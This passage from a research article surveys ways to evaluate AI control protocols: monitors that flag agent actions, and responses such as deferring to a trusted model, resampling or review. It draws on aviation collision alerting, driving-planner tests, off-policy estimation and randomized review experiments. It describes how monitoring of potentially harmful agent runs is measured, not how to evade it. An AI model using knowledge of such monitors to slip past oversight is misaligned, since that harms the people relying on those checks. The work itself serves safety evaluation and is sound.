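The median deletion changed none of the three, whereas nearly every early handover in Gonuguntla's experiment changed the agent's commands. The measures differ, since an agent can word its next search differently and still find equally good paragraphs. But the contrast suggests that many small changes to a run do not change its result.

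Those changes are hard to identify from a recording. The researchers gave a model the question with one paragraph at a time and checked whether the paragraph improved the answer. This score had almost no relation to the effect of deleting the paragraph (rank correlation −0.026). For example, one question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A paragraph that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party was useless by itself, yet it gave the agent the name for its next search.

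The paper uses the term "bridge evidence" for paragraphs that don't improve the answer by themselves but whose deletion leaves the agent worse off. These made up 35.7% of the paragraphs the agent read. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that the share would be almost the same if the two properties were unrelated. Only 3.3% of paragraphs improved the answer by themselves, and 36.85% of deletions left the agent worse off, so the expected share would be 0.967 × 36.85%, or 35.6%. The correlation between a paragraph's value by itself and the effect of deleting it was again close to zero when they used search-engine scores in place of the answering model.

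A more serious weakness is that the experiment has no control in which the agent continues from the same point with nothing deleted. The researchers set the temperature to 0, but that does not make runs repeatable. After a deletion, answers improved by an average of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.41. If rerunning the agent were enough to change its answer, one would see the same pattern of large changes in both directions that nearly cancel out. Some of the 36.85% are therefore probably due to chance, and without a control nobody can say how many.

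Recordings can give exact results for a search agent that never reacts to what it finds. *DetouR* (2026) tests a method for adding results to an agent's searches. One of the agents it tests writes all its queries in advance, so the recorded queries remain correct whatever the searches return. Three others choose each query after reading the previous results. For these, the paper also reports live runs, which reuse the recording only up to the first search the method changed.

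## What have aviation and driving learned from testing both ways?

Engineers designing aircraft collision warnings faced this problem long before anyone monitored AI agents. A warning makes the pilot change course, so a recording of an unwarned flight doesn't show how the warned flight would have ended. But aircraft move according to known equations, so engineers can simulate the same encounter with and without the warning. Automated driving provides another kind of evidence, because researchers have scored some driving systems both on recordings and in tests where the system actually drives.

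### Two flight paths for every alert

*A unified methodology for the evaluation of hazard alerting systems*, Kuchar's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compares two paths that start at the moment of an alert. On the nominal path, nobody warns the pilot and the flight continues. On the avoidance path, the pilot hears the alert and carries out an evasive maneuver. The engineer computes the probability of an accident along each path, as Hansman explains in *Information & Signal Detection Theory*, MIT lecture slides that draw on Kuchar's notes. The outcomes on the nominal and avoidance paths are the potential outcomes *Y*₀ and *Y*ᵣ from the causal model.

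A real flight follows only one of the paths, so it may be hard to say afterwards whether an alert was false, as Winder and Kuchar (2000) note in *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention*. In a simulation, every alert falls into one of four groups:

| | Safe after the alert | Collision after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Would have been safe without it | Unnecessary alert | Induced collision |
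| Would have collided without it | Correct detection | Late alert |

An induced collision is caused by the pilot's response to an alert and would not have happened if the pilot had ignored the alert or never received it. A recording of an unwarned flight shows whether the aircraft collided without an alert, but it can't show whether they would have collided with one, because that depends on the pilot's maneuver.

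An ordinary detection curve, called a receiver operating characteristic or ROC curve, plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. Both rates depend only on the rows. Kuchar's System Operating Characteristic (SOC) curve also varies the threshold, but it plots two other quantities:

P(FA) = share of alerts after which the flight would have been safe anyway,

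P(SA) = share of alerts after which the flight is safe once the pilot has responded.

A collision without any alert counts as an alert that failed. If the two shares are equal, the alerts make no difference to the number of collisions, so points on the diagonal of the plot mean no benefit. Points below it mean that the alerts cause more collisions than they prevent. Subtracting one share from the other gives

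P(SA) − P(FA) = (correct detections − induced collisions) / all alerts.

This is the same comparison of recoveries with disruptions that decided whether a critic helped an agent.

Suppose a system issues 100 alerts, 80 of them false. If no pilot maneuvered, 80 flights would end safely. With one maneuver, pilots escape 19 of the 20 real threats and collide after one of the false alarms, so 98 flights end safely. With another, they escape 16 of the 20 threats but collide after 15 of the false alarms, so 81 flights end safely. Both maneuvers have the same point on the detection curve, but on the SOC plot the first is 18 percentage points above the diagonal and the second is only 1 point above it.

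In his slides, Hansman recommends the simpler ROC approach for threats inside the aircraft, such as an engine fire or low oil pressure. He recommends the SOC approach for traffic, terrain and weather, where the aircraft's path and the pilot's response may matter.

### One alerting rule, two maneuvers

*Performance Evaluation of Evasion Maneuvers for Parallel Approach Collision Avoidance* (Winder and Kuchar, 2000) used this method to compare two responses to the same alerts. Two aircraft approach parallel runways, and one may blunder, meaning it leaves its approach path and may head toward the other. An experimental NASA rule projects the blundering aircraft's possible paths and alerts the other pilot if the two aircraft could come within 550 feet of each other, horizontally and vertically, in the next 13 seconds.

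The pilot could respond with a turn-climb, turning 45 degrees away while climbing, or with a climb-only maneuver, climbing straight ahead. The climb-only maneuver resembles the procedure for an aborted landing, which pilots already know, and is less likely to bring the aircraft into the path of other traffic.

It also passed a first check. Winder and Kuchar simulated a severe blunder with a perfect alert, issued the instant the blunder began. The straight climb kept the aircraft about 700 feet apart, and the turn-climb kept them nearly 2,500 feet apart. They defined a collision as a separation of less than 500 feet, so both maneuvers avoided one.

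They then simulated 36,270 encounters with the actual alerting rule, at each of several runway spacings. Whenever the rule issued an alert, the program computed both the evasive path and the path without a maneuver. These are the results for blunders with runways 2,500 feet apart and a pilot who reacts in two seconds:

| | Turn-climb | Climb-only |
|---|---|---|
| Blunders that ended in a collision | 0.013% | 0.50% |
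| False alarms that induced a collision | 0.66% | 25% |

The climb-only maneuver led to about 40 times as many collisions. The false alarms were identical, because the maneuver begins only after the alert. Measuring the alerting rule alone could not have revealed the difference in collisions.

The rates correspond to roughly 150 collisions with the climb-only maneuver and four with the turn-climb, so the exact ratio could change with slightly different starting positions. The SOC curves also show a clear benefit from the turn-climb, while the climb-only results stayed so close to the diagonal that Winder and Kuchar found them hard to distinguish from having no alerts.

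A perfect alert had hidden this weakness because it is never late or false. The actual rule sometimes mispredicted the other aircraft's path, and the turn-climb worked better when it did, presumably because it creates more distance in the available time.

The comparison could have been unfair to the straight climb, because NASA had chosen the alert settings with the turn-climb in mind. A slower maneuver needs earlier alerts, which produce more false alarms. Winder and Kuchar therefore varied the prediction time from 5 to 25 seconds and the horizontal distance from 350 to 750 feet, but found no setting that clearly made up for the straight climb's weaker performance. They also found that the turn-climb had more benefit with an 11-second pilot reaction time than the straight climb had with a two-second one.

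The simulation was simpler than a real airport. The blunders were hypothetical, and the analysis gave each kind equal weight. The blundering aircraft never responded to an alert, and air traffic controllers never stepped in. The endangered pilot always obeyed alerts, although Winder and Kuchar note that pilots who receive too many false alarms may start to respond erratically. The factor of 40 is therefore a comparison under shared assumptions, not a prediction of the number of accidents.

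Their companion report warns against defining the hazard too narrowly. A system designed only to prevent collisions between aircraft might send a pilot into the ground, so the test has to count crashes into the ground too. Someone testing an agent protocol likewise needs to count new kinds of damage the response causes, such as a half-moved database, along with the harm the monitor is designed to detect.

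Simulating the maneuver during design does not guarantee the intended level of safety either. Carpenter and Kuchar (1997), in *A Probability-Based Alerting Logic for Aircraft on Parallel Approach*, designed an alerting rule around the estimated probability of a collision during the evasive maneuver. They aimed for one accident per 1,000 blunders that triggered an alert. When they tested the finished rule in simulated approaches with both aircraft at the same altitude, the accident rate was about one in 250. Letting the rule choose between two maneuvers made almost no difference.

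### How engineers test collision avoidance today

Airliners carry TCAS II, a system that tells pilots to climb, descend or change their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. A newer system, ACAS Xa, is intended to succeed it. Stroeve writes in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that engineers validate such systems mainly with large sets of simulated encounters, plus a smaller number of tests with human pilots in simulators.

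Recordings have an important role in this process. Engineers fit statistical models to large amounts of radar data to learn how aircraft come close to one another, then use the models to generate encounters. From there, the simulation computes the advice, the pilot's response and the resulting flight paths. A central measure is the risk ratio,

risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it),

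where a near collision means at most 100 feet of vertical and 500 feet of horizontal separation. If the system reduces near collisions from 100 to 10 in the same set of encounters, the risk ratio is 0.1. Both numbers come from simulated flights, and the recorded traffic supplies only the patterns from which the encounters start.

Even here, engineers have used a shortcut that resembles replay. Altimeters are slightly inaccurate, but validation studies have often simulated each encounter without altimeter errors and then added a random error to the final vertical distance. This assumes that the aircraft would have flown the same paths with inaccurate altimeters. But an inaccurate reading can change the system's advice, and therefore the path the pilots fly.

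In one of Stroeve's examples, two aircraft passed with 684 feet of vertical separation when there were no errors. The separation was 734 feet with errors that left the sequence of advice unchanged. Other errors caused the system to mix up which aircraft was higher, so its advice was for the lower one to climb and the upper one to descend, and they passed with 516 feet of separation. In a different encounter, the separation was 1,376 feet in the error-free simulation, but one run with errors ended in a near collision.

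Stroeve compared the shortcut with full simulations on four sets of 50,000 encounters. For straight flight paths, both methods gave almost no near collisions. In the three sets with turns or changes in vertical speed, the estimated probability of a near collision was higher with full simulation than with the shortcut, by 6% to 8% for TCAS II and by 10% to 63% for ACAS Xa. These percentages show how wrong the shortcut can be, but not how much it has distorted estimates of overall risk, because the sets did not reflect how often each kind of encounter occurs in real traffic.

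The larger errors for ACAS Xa may come from how its designers optimized it, which was over many rounds of simulation. Stroeve suggests that tests using the shortcut may have favored a version less robust to altimeter errors. A developer who tunes a protocol on replay scores could make the same mistake and choose a version whose replay score is too high.

Pilot behavior affected the results more than altimeter errors or the choice between the two systems. In one encounter with ACAS Xa, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart when both pilots responded normally and 450 feet apart when one did nothing. When both responded but one was slow, the aircraft nearly collided, because the slow pilot had only just begun to follow the first instruction when the system reversed it.

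*Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles* (Kuchar, 1997) found something similar for cars. In a simplified model of a rear-end collision warning, uncertainty about the driver's reaction time mattered most and the expected sensor errors had little effect, so better detection would have improved that system little.

### Open-loop and closed-loop driving tests

An automated car has a planner, a program that chooses the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. In an open-loop test, the planner receives recorded sensor data and proposes a path, but the car never follows it, so the next input is the same whatever the planner proposed. The traditional score is the distance between the proposed path and the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the proposed path, usually in a simulator, and the planner must choose its next path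 from wherever the car ends up.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, compares testing on recordings with testing in closed-loop simulation. Comparing a planner's paths with recorded ones is easy to repeat on a large scale, but can't measure whether the planner recovers from its own mistakes. Closed-loop simulation can measure this, but it takes far more computing, varies from run to run and may not resemble real roads closely enough. The NAVSIM benchmark is a compromise. It uses real sensor data and simulates the car along its proposed path for four seconds, while the other vehicles keep to their recorded paths whatever the car does.

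*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for systems tested both ways. The closed-loop results come from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle.

Wang and colleagues compared the driving scores of seven systems with their distance from the recorded path. Rank correlation (ρ) measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. A smaller distance is supposed to be better, so a perfect predictor would have ρ = −1. They report ρ = −0.36, which could easily be chance (p = 0.43). Recalculating ρ from their printed figures gives −0.14, and leaving out the one system with both the largest distance and the lowest driving score changes that to +0.37.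 These data don't show that staying close to the recorded path predicts good driving.

NAVSIM's score was a much better predictor. Its formula is

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12.

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. A failure on either can reduce the score to zero. The weighted average covers the time margin before a possible collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). Across eight systems, the score had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score.

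| System | NAVSIM score | Progress (EP) | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The NAVSIM score puts 25 of the 28 pairs in the same order as closed-loop driving does. Two of the three mistakes involve SafeDrive, which ranks third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed-loop driving. Of the eight, it does best at avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a time margin. Wang and colleagues conclude that it drives too cautiously, and that its slow driving lowers its score when it has to complete a route.

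That explanation is plausible in general but fits these data poorly. Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which overtake SafeDrive in the closed-loop ranking, both made less progress than it did on NAVSIM. Wang and colleagues also say that this version of the driving score moves the penalty for slow driving into a separate measure. They did not test whether caution caused the reversal. Chance may have contributed, since scores for the same system can vary by about five points between runs and the reversed pairs differ by only six to nine.

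### When a score on recordings is good enough

These results are a serious argument for recordings. A well-designed score on recorded data can apparently sort strong planners from weak ones in a fraction of the time needed for simulated driving, which takes hours per system. Recordings also contain real sensor data, whereas a closed-loop simulator may be unrealistic in ways that matter. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo that found an even closer connection within a single family of models, where errors on recordings and failures in closed-loop driving followed a regular mathematical relationship as the models grew. This relationship did not hold across different designs. A developer comparing successive versions of one system may therefore have more reason to trust recordings than one choosing between unrelated systems.

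Recordings are also convenient when the real situation is hard to repeat. *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026), a new benchmark for highway work zones, still scores planners by their distance from the recorded path. It also counts how often the planned path would hit a recorded obstacle, which gives some information about safety when a planner departs from what the human driver did.

But eight systems is a small sample, and a rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.55 to 0.98. For the seven systems ranked by distance, the interval around −0.36 runs from about −0.88 to 0.54, so these samples don't rule out that distance predicts nearly as well. Only three systems appear in both comparisons, and the two comparisons account for slow driving differently in their closed-loop scores.

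Much of the agreement also comes from the weakest systems. NAVSIM ranks the bottom three correctly, but among the top five the correlation falls to 0.60. The score therefore helps least when developers are choosing between good candidates, as they usually have to.

Scores for avoiding collisions had a correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop results, compared with 0.83 for progress. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on avoiding collisions, which makes them hard to tell apart. Agents that rarely cause serious harm would be just as hard to rank by the harm visible in recordings.

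A correct ranking doesn't provide the rates that a protocol's developer needs. Hydra-NeXt and WoTE differ by 0.3 points on NAVSIM, but Hydra-NeXt completed 50% of its closed-loop routes successfully, while WoTE completed 31%. A developer deciding whether preventing one harm justifies losing two tasks needs to know how many harms the protocol can be expected to prevent and how many tasks it can be expected to lose.

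NAVSIM's success also depends on simulating what would happen if the car followed the new path, using the car's motion and the shape of the road. Keeping the other vehicles on their recorded paths is often reasonable for a few seconds, but it can mislead. If the car cuts in front of another vehicle, that vehicle continues as recorded, although a real driver might brake or swerve. Small differences can also grow after the four seconds end. Wang and colleagues suggest that a slightly slow car may miss a green light and fall far behind.

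For a text agent, a tester can sometimes compute the immediate effect of an action in a similar way. If a trusted model proposes a different pattern for deleting branches, a program can match it against the recorded list of branches and count how many it would delete. But there is no equation for how the user would answer a question the first agent never asked, or for what the agent would plan after reading the answer. Models trained to imitate users and environments might supply such responses, though with some errors.

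The driving comparison also ranks planners, which are closer to agents than to complete protocols. A useful proxy for a protocol would have to include the response.

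## Can the missing outcomes be estimated without running every protocol?

A developer with three monitors, ten thresholds and four responses has 120 protocols to choose from, and running each one 1,000 times would take 120,000 live runs. For each protocol, replay supplies every figure the developer needs except the average outcome of the flagged runs after the system has responded. Estimating that average from existing records would save most of the live runs. Researchers call the general problem of using records of one way of making decisions to estimate how well another would do off-policy evaluation.

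### Worst-case bounds

A tester can work out the best and worst possible results even with no information about the response. In the example of 1,000 recorded runs, the monitor flagged 135. The other 865 contained 10 harms and 684 completed tasks, and these figures hold under any protocol that uses this monitor. There would be 10 harms if no flagged run ended in harm after the response, and 145 if every flagged run did. The harm rate therefore lies between 1.0% and 14.5%. By the same reasoning, the completion rate lies between 68.4% and 81.9%.

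Manski applied this reasoning to the effects of treatments in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran had already used it in 1953 for surveys with missing data, but abandoned it because the results were often so conservative.

For any outcome between 0 and 1, the distance between the two limits equals the share of flagged runs, here 13.5 percentage points. More recordings would make the estimate of each limit more precise but wouldn't bring the limits closer together. The bounds are the same for deferring and for resampling, so they can't help the developer choose between the two. They also can't show that responding is better than doing nothing. The unmonitored agent caused harm in 5.0% of runs, so the protocol could lower that rate by up to 4.0 points or raise it by up to 9.5. Bounds from an archive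 without responses always allow for no effect, because every flagged run might end just as it did in the recording.

The bounds become useful when flags are rare. If the monitor flags one run in 200, they are half a percentage point wide, which is narrow enough for most decisions about usefulness but may be too wide for decisions about safety. For example, if harmful unflagged runs make up 0.1% of all runs, the protocol's harm rate lies between 0.1% and 0.6%, a sixfold range.

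Extra assumptions can narrow the range. If the response never turns a harmless run into a harmful one, at most 40 of the 135 flagged runs can end in harm, and the upper limit falls from 14.5% to 5.0%. This assumption is plausible for most systems that stop the run, but a trusted model that takes over can cause harm itself. The equivalent assumption for usefulness is that a response never causes a run to fail when it would have succeeded. This was clearly wrong for the critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested.

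The range also narrows if the records contain the response in some situations. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) estimates the effect where the records cover both options and applies worst-case limits only to the rest. Suppose the developer has already deferred at random on all kinds of flagged tasks except database work, which accounts for 20 of the 135 flagged runs and 6 of the 40 harms in them. In the other 115 runs, deferring prevents all 34 harms. With deferring, the 20 database runs could produce anywhere from 0 to 20 harms, compared with the 6 on record. Leaving aside sampling error, deferring therefore lowers the harm rate by between 2.0 and 4.0 points, so the developer knows that it helps.

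Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, also assume that similar situations have similar outcomes. If two situations are a distance *d* apart, their expected outcomes may differ by at most *L* × *d*, for some number *L* that the tester chooses. Suppose deferring completes 60% of tasks in one kind of situation, and the records don't cover another kind that is 0.1 away. With *L* = 2, the completion rate there lies between 40% and 80%. With *L* = 5, it lies between 10% and 100%.

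*L* is hard to choose. When Khan and colleagues tried several values on a dataset with eight measurements per case, *L* = 1 and *L* = 2 were inconsistent with the data once the sample was large enough. *L* = 5 was consistent with the data, but it allows two cases that differ by 0.2 in a single measurement to have completely different outcomes. An assumption weak enough to be true may therefore rule out very little. For an AI agent, the tester would also need a sensible measure of distance between two long histories of text and actions. If the system responded in none of the recorded runs, there are no covered situations to extrapolate from.

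### Importance weighting

When the records do contain the response, the tester can reweight them. Suppose the developer's system handed the rest of the run to the trusted model after a random third of first flags and otherwise did nothing. It handed over 45 of the 135 flagged runs, and of those 45, 18 completed the task and none caused harm. To estimate what would happen if the system always deferred, the tester drops the 90 flagged runs without a handover and counts each of the other 45 three times. With the 684 unflagged runs that completed the task, the estimated completion rate is (684 + 3 × 18)/1,000 = 73.8%, and the estimated harm rate is 1.0%. Both match the live results for defer-to-trusted in the example, although with only 45 handovers the completion estimate has a margin of about two percentage points either way.

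In general, a run's weight is the probability of its choices under the new protocol divided by their probability under the old one:

*w* = ∏ π_new(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) / π_old(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁),

estimated *V*(new) = average of *w* · *Y* over the recorded runs.

Here aᵢ stands for whatever the two protocols may choose differently, such as whether to respond or which action to carry out. The environment's probabilities are the same under both protocols and cancel out, so the tester doesn't need to know them. The method does need coverage, meaning the old protocol must have had some chance of making every choice the new one could make.

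An archive of unmonitored runs lacks that coverage, because the old system responded to a flag with probability zero, but the calculation still produces an estimate. All 135 flagged runs get a weight of zero, since the new protocol never ignores a flag, and the other 865 get a weight of one. Completion comes out at 684/1,000 = 68.4% and harm at 1.0%, which are the lower limits of the worst-case bounds. A common variant divides by the total weight instead of the number of runs. It gives 79.1% and 1.2%, which amounts to assuming that the flagged runs would have had the same completion and harm rates as the unflagged ones. Both sets of estimates are the same however the new protocol responds to a flag, and nothing in the output shows that most of the relevant evidence is missing.

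Another approach is to train a model that predicts the outcome from the history and the response. Doubly robust estimation combines such predictions with weighting. The tester predicts the outcome of deferring for all 135 flagged runs, then corrects the total by the weighted errors in the 45 runs where the system did defer. If the model predicts a 50% chance of completion every time, the predicted totals are 67.5 completions for the 135 runs and 22.5 for the 45. The 45 runs actually had 18 completions, an error of −4.5. Multiplying this error by three and adding it to 67.5 gives 54, the right answer. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities behind the weights are correct. Good predictions also make it more precise, because the large weights then multiply small errors. But if the system never deferred in the recorded runs, the tester has no outcomes with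 which to correct the predictions. The tester then has to assume that the model is accurate for situations missing from its training data, an assumption that Khan and colleagues call strong and unverifiable.

Resampling is a partial exception. Suppose the system adds nothing to the prompt and keeps asking until the monitor passes a proposal. Every run this protocol can produce is one that the agent could also have produced alone, without triggering a flag, so the archive does cover it. Let F(h) be the probability that the monitor flags the agent's next proposal after history h. The tester drops the flagged runs and gives each of the others the weight

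*w* = ∏ 1 / [1 − F(hᵢ₋₁)].

In the branch-deletion example, F was one half, so runs that passed this point without a flag count double. With that weighting, the smaller deletion gets 20% and the question to the user gets 80%, which are their correct shares under resampling. The transcript doesn't include F, so to estimate it the tester has to draw extra proposals from the agent at each recorded step, without needing to carry them out. The weights stay close to one if flags are rare. Weighting doesn't work if the agent learns that the system rejected its proposal, as it does in most products.

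In principle, a tester could treat defer-to-trusted the same way, with the two models as two ways of choosing text. The weight for each recorded action would be the trusted model's probability of that action divided by the first agent's. These weights exist because a language model that samples its text freely gives almost any text some probability. Gonuguntla names two obstacles. One is coverage, because the first agent gives a vanishingly small probability to most of what another model would write. If the trusted model would ask the user which branches to remove, for example, the recordings are unlikely to contain that question in similar words. The other is the length of the runs.

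### What happens to the weights in long runs

Weights multiply from step to step, so even modest differences between two models become extreme. Suppose each step multiplies a run's weight by 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The average weight remains exactly 1, but the weights become more and more unequal. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted runs that would give the same precision. For *n* runs of *T* steps it is roughly

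*n* · (average *w*)² / average *w*² = *n* / 1.25ᵀ,

because the average of 0.5² and 1.5² is 1.25.

| Steps | Effective sample size of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 5 | 328 |
| 10 | 107 |
| 20 | 12 |
| 50 | 0.014 |

A value below one means the estimate is less precise than a single live run. After 50 steps, the tester would need about 70 million recordings to match the precision of 1,000 live runs. A typical 50-step run, with 25 factors of each kind, has a weight of less than 0.001, while the largest possible weight is more than 600 million. The average depends on a few runs with very large weights, which the archive almost certainly doesn't contain.

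Real models differ by more than this. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, calculated weights for agents on four benchmarks, where recorded runs averaged between 6 and 30 steps. The weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. On one benchmark where no score can exceed 1, a doubly robust estimate was about 6 × 10²⁰. Dividing by the total weight prevents estimates this large, but then one run often determines the whole estimate. The weights were also only approximate, because the recorded agents always chose their most probable text.

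*OTROPE* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models from logs, describes the same instability for long single responses. It proposes avoiding the weights by matching a new model's responses to recorded ones that already have scores. For an agent, though, every response after the first depends on what the environment returned.

Weighting is still an option when the only thing that changes is whether the system responds. In the example where a random third of first flags lead to a handover, each run contains at most one random decision, and no weight exceeds three. The developer also knows the exact probabilities because they set them.

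### Learned simulators

A second model could learn from recordings to simulate how an agent's environment reacts, and a new agent could then act inside the simulation. Liu and colleagues built a simulator that works this way, without running the new agent in the real environment.

Their simulator compresses the text of each observation into 64 numbers. When the agent acts, a diffusion model generates the numbers for the next observation. It starts from random noise and removes it in 50 small steps, guided by the history and the agent's action. A small adapter turns these numbers into eight vectors that the agent's language model can read in place of text, and the agent chooses its next action. Other parts of the simulator predict the reward and whether the run has ended. The researchers usually simulated 32 runs for each estimate and averaged the scores. Generating a whole observation at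 once avoids the errors that build up when a model writes it word by word, but errors can still accumulate from one observation to the next.

The simulator also steers toward observations that make the agent's own later actions more probable. That is hard to justify, because a real server's reply depends on the command it receives, not on which agent will read it. The steering term appears because the derivation leaves out the recorded agent's probabilities, which a tester often doesn't know. It would disappear with the full weights from the importance-weighting formula. The steering term did seem to help in practice. Without it, agreement between the simulated and true rankings on WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 0.90 to 0.30, although each ranking contained only five items.

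Liu and colleagues created agents of different quality by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of published agents' actions with random ones. They trained the simulator on 256 to 744 runs by other agents and compared its ranking of the five versions with the ranking from live runs. The rank correlation averaged 0.82 across six tests, while the older methods averaged between −0.61 and 0.48.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because a tester could have guessed most of the ranking. In the five tests with a single agent, assuming that more random actions mean a lower score gives an average correlation of 0.95, based on the paper's figures. The simulator produced that same order in two of the tests and a less accurate one in the other three. Liu and colleagues found the same problem in a competing method, which was designed so that its estimates fell as randomness increased. Its correlations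 were about 0.9, but they averaged 0.10 after this advantage was removed. Liu and colleagues did not build the pattern into their own simulator, so it must have learned something from the recordings. The tests do not show whether it could rank agents that differ in subtler ways.

Its estimates of the scores themselves were far too high. These are the results for one agent on ALFWorld's household tasks and another on HotpotQA's questions:

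| Random actions | ALFWorld: live | ALFWorld: simulated | HotpotQA: live | HotpotQA: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.165 | 0.508 |
| 25% | 0.139 | 0.789 | 0.151 | 0.496 |
| 50% | 0.056 | 0.789 | 0.082 | 0.454 |
| 75% | 0.028 | 0.767 | 0.095 | 0.418 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 0.778 | 0.065 | 0.364 |

On ALFWorld, completely random actions never solved a task, but the simulator gave them a score of 0.778. The true gap between the best and worst versions was 25 points, but the simulated gap was only 1.4 points. One likely cause is that the researchers repeated each successful run five times during training because such runs were rare in the recordings. A tester could not use numbers like these to estimate how many harms a protocol prevents.

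The simulator's design keeps its observations close to the recorded ones, which is another problem for testing responses. An archive of unmonitored runs contains no refusals and no answers to questions that only the trusted model would ask, so the simulator has no examples of what follows either. Liu and colleagues give no limit on the total error and did not test agents whose behavior lies entirely outside the recordings. A protocol's monitor would also have to judge simulated observations that are only vectors, but most monitors read text.

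Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how well a simulator fits its training data and how accurate its estimates are. Gonuguntla argues that live continuations from recorded prefixes are the only way to check any estimator of this kind. Liu and colleagues suggest a reasonable compromise: use the simulator for a first ranking, then test the best candidates with a small number of live runs. For responses absent from the recordings, even that ranking would need testing before it could be used.

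### Randomized responses

A developer can make new records that contain the response instead of trying to repair old ones. Sawarni and colleagues randomize whether the system responds at each tool call, and show that a single set of such runs can be used to score many rules for when to respond.

Their main test uses τ-bench Retail, in which an agent handles order and account requests from simulated customers under a store's policies. They used 228 tasks, half original and half variants, and ran each one ten times, for 2,280 runs per agent. One agent ran on GPT-5 nano and the other on Claude Haiku 5.5. Whenever an agent proposed a tool call, the program either carried it out directly or sent it to a reviewer, with equal probability. The reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, was given the policies, the conversation and the proposed call, and could approve the call or intervene. The run then continued live,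 and the program chose at random again at the next tool call.

Sawarni and colleagues estimate three effects, which differ in what the system does at the other tool calls:

- The effect with randomized continuation is the change in the average outcome from reviewing one call, when coin flips still decide about all later calls.
- The effect with no later review is the change from reviewing one call, when the system carries out all later calls directly.
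- The policy gain is the change from following a rule throughout the run, such as reviewing every order cancellation, compared with never reviewing anything.

The distinction can matter a lot, as in the earlier example of an agent that retries a blocked deletion once and a reviewer that stops every deletion it sees. Reviewing the first attempt reduces harm by 50 percentage points if a coin flip decides whether the second is reviewed, and does not reduce it at all if there is no later review. Reviewing every deletion reduces harm by 100 points.

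For the effect with randomized continuation, Sawarni and colleagues use a doubly robust estimate. A model predicts the chance of success with a review, *m*₁, and without one, *m*₀. Each tool call then gets a score, where *Y* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed:

*m*₁ − *m*₀ + 2(*Y* − *m*₁) if the coin chose a review,

*m*₁ − *m*₀ − 2(*Y* − *m*₀) if it did not.

The factor of 2 is the weight for a choice with probability one half. Suppose the model predicts a 0.6 chance of success with a review and 0.5 without. A reviewed call then scores 0.1 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.9 if the run succeeds and 0.1 − 2 × 0.6 = −1.1 if it fails. Single scores mean little, but their average estimates the effect of reviewing. This estimate is right on average, even when the predictions are poor, because the researchers set the coin's probability themselves.

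This method showed that reviewing helped GPT-5 nano both on look-ups and on database changes. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing look-ups made almost no difference on average, but reviewing look-ups of account details did help. A developer could therefore review only some kinds of call and save most of the cost.

The policy gain is harder to estimate, because few randomized runs happen to follow a given rule from start to finish. In a run with ten tool calls, all ten coin flips match the rule only once in 1,024 times. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use every run and correct its outcome wherever the coin and the rule disagree:

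*V*(π) = average over the randomized runs of: *Y* + Σ [π(hₜ) − *A*ₜ] · *b*(hₜ; π).

π(hₜ) is 1 if the rule calls for a review at point *t* and 0 if not, and *A*ₜ is 1 if the coin called for one and 0 if not. *b*(hₜ; π) is the estimated effect of reviewing at that point if the system follows the rule afterwards. The tester adds this effect if the rule would have reviewed a call that the coin skipped, and subtracts it if the coin reviewed a call that the rule would have skipped. Suppose a run failed, so its outcome is 0, and the coin skipped a cancellation where the effect of a review is 0.06 but reviewed a look-up where the effect is 0.01. Under a rule that reviews only cancellations, the corrected outcome is 0 + 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05.

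Randomization alone does not guarantee that these effects are right, because they come from a model that assumes the value of a review is a weighted sum of 24 features, with separate weights for each of four phases of the task. The features include which tool the agent wants to use and whether an earlier call returned an error. If a review's value depends on something else, such as how clearly the customer explained the problem, the estimated gain may be wrong.

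To check the estimates, Sawarni and colleagues chose nine rules and ran each one live 456 times with GPT-5 nano. Both methods estimated a gain above zero for all nine rules. Their 95% intervals overlapped for every rule, and for eight of the nine, the live estimate fell inside the interval from the randomized runs. The live checks took 4,104 runs to score nine rules, while the 2,280 randomized runs can be used to score any number of rules based on the same features.

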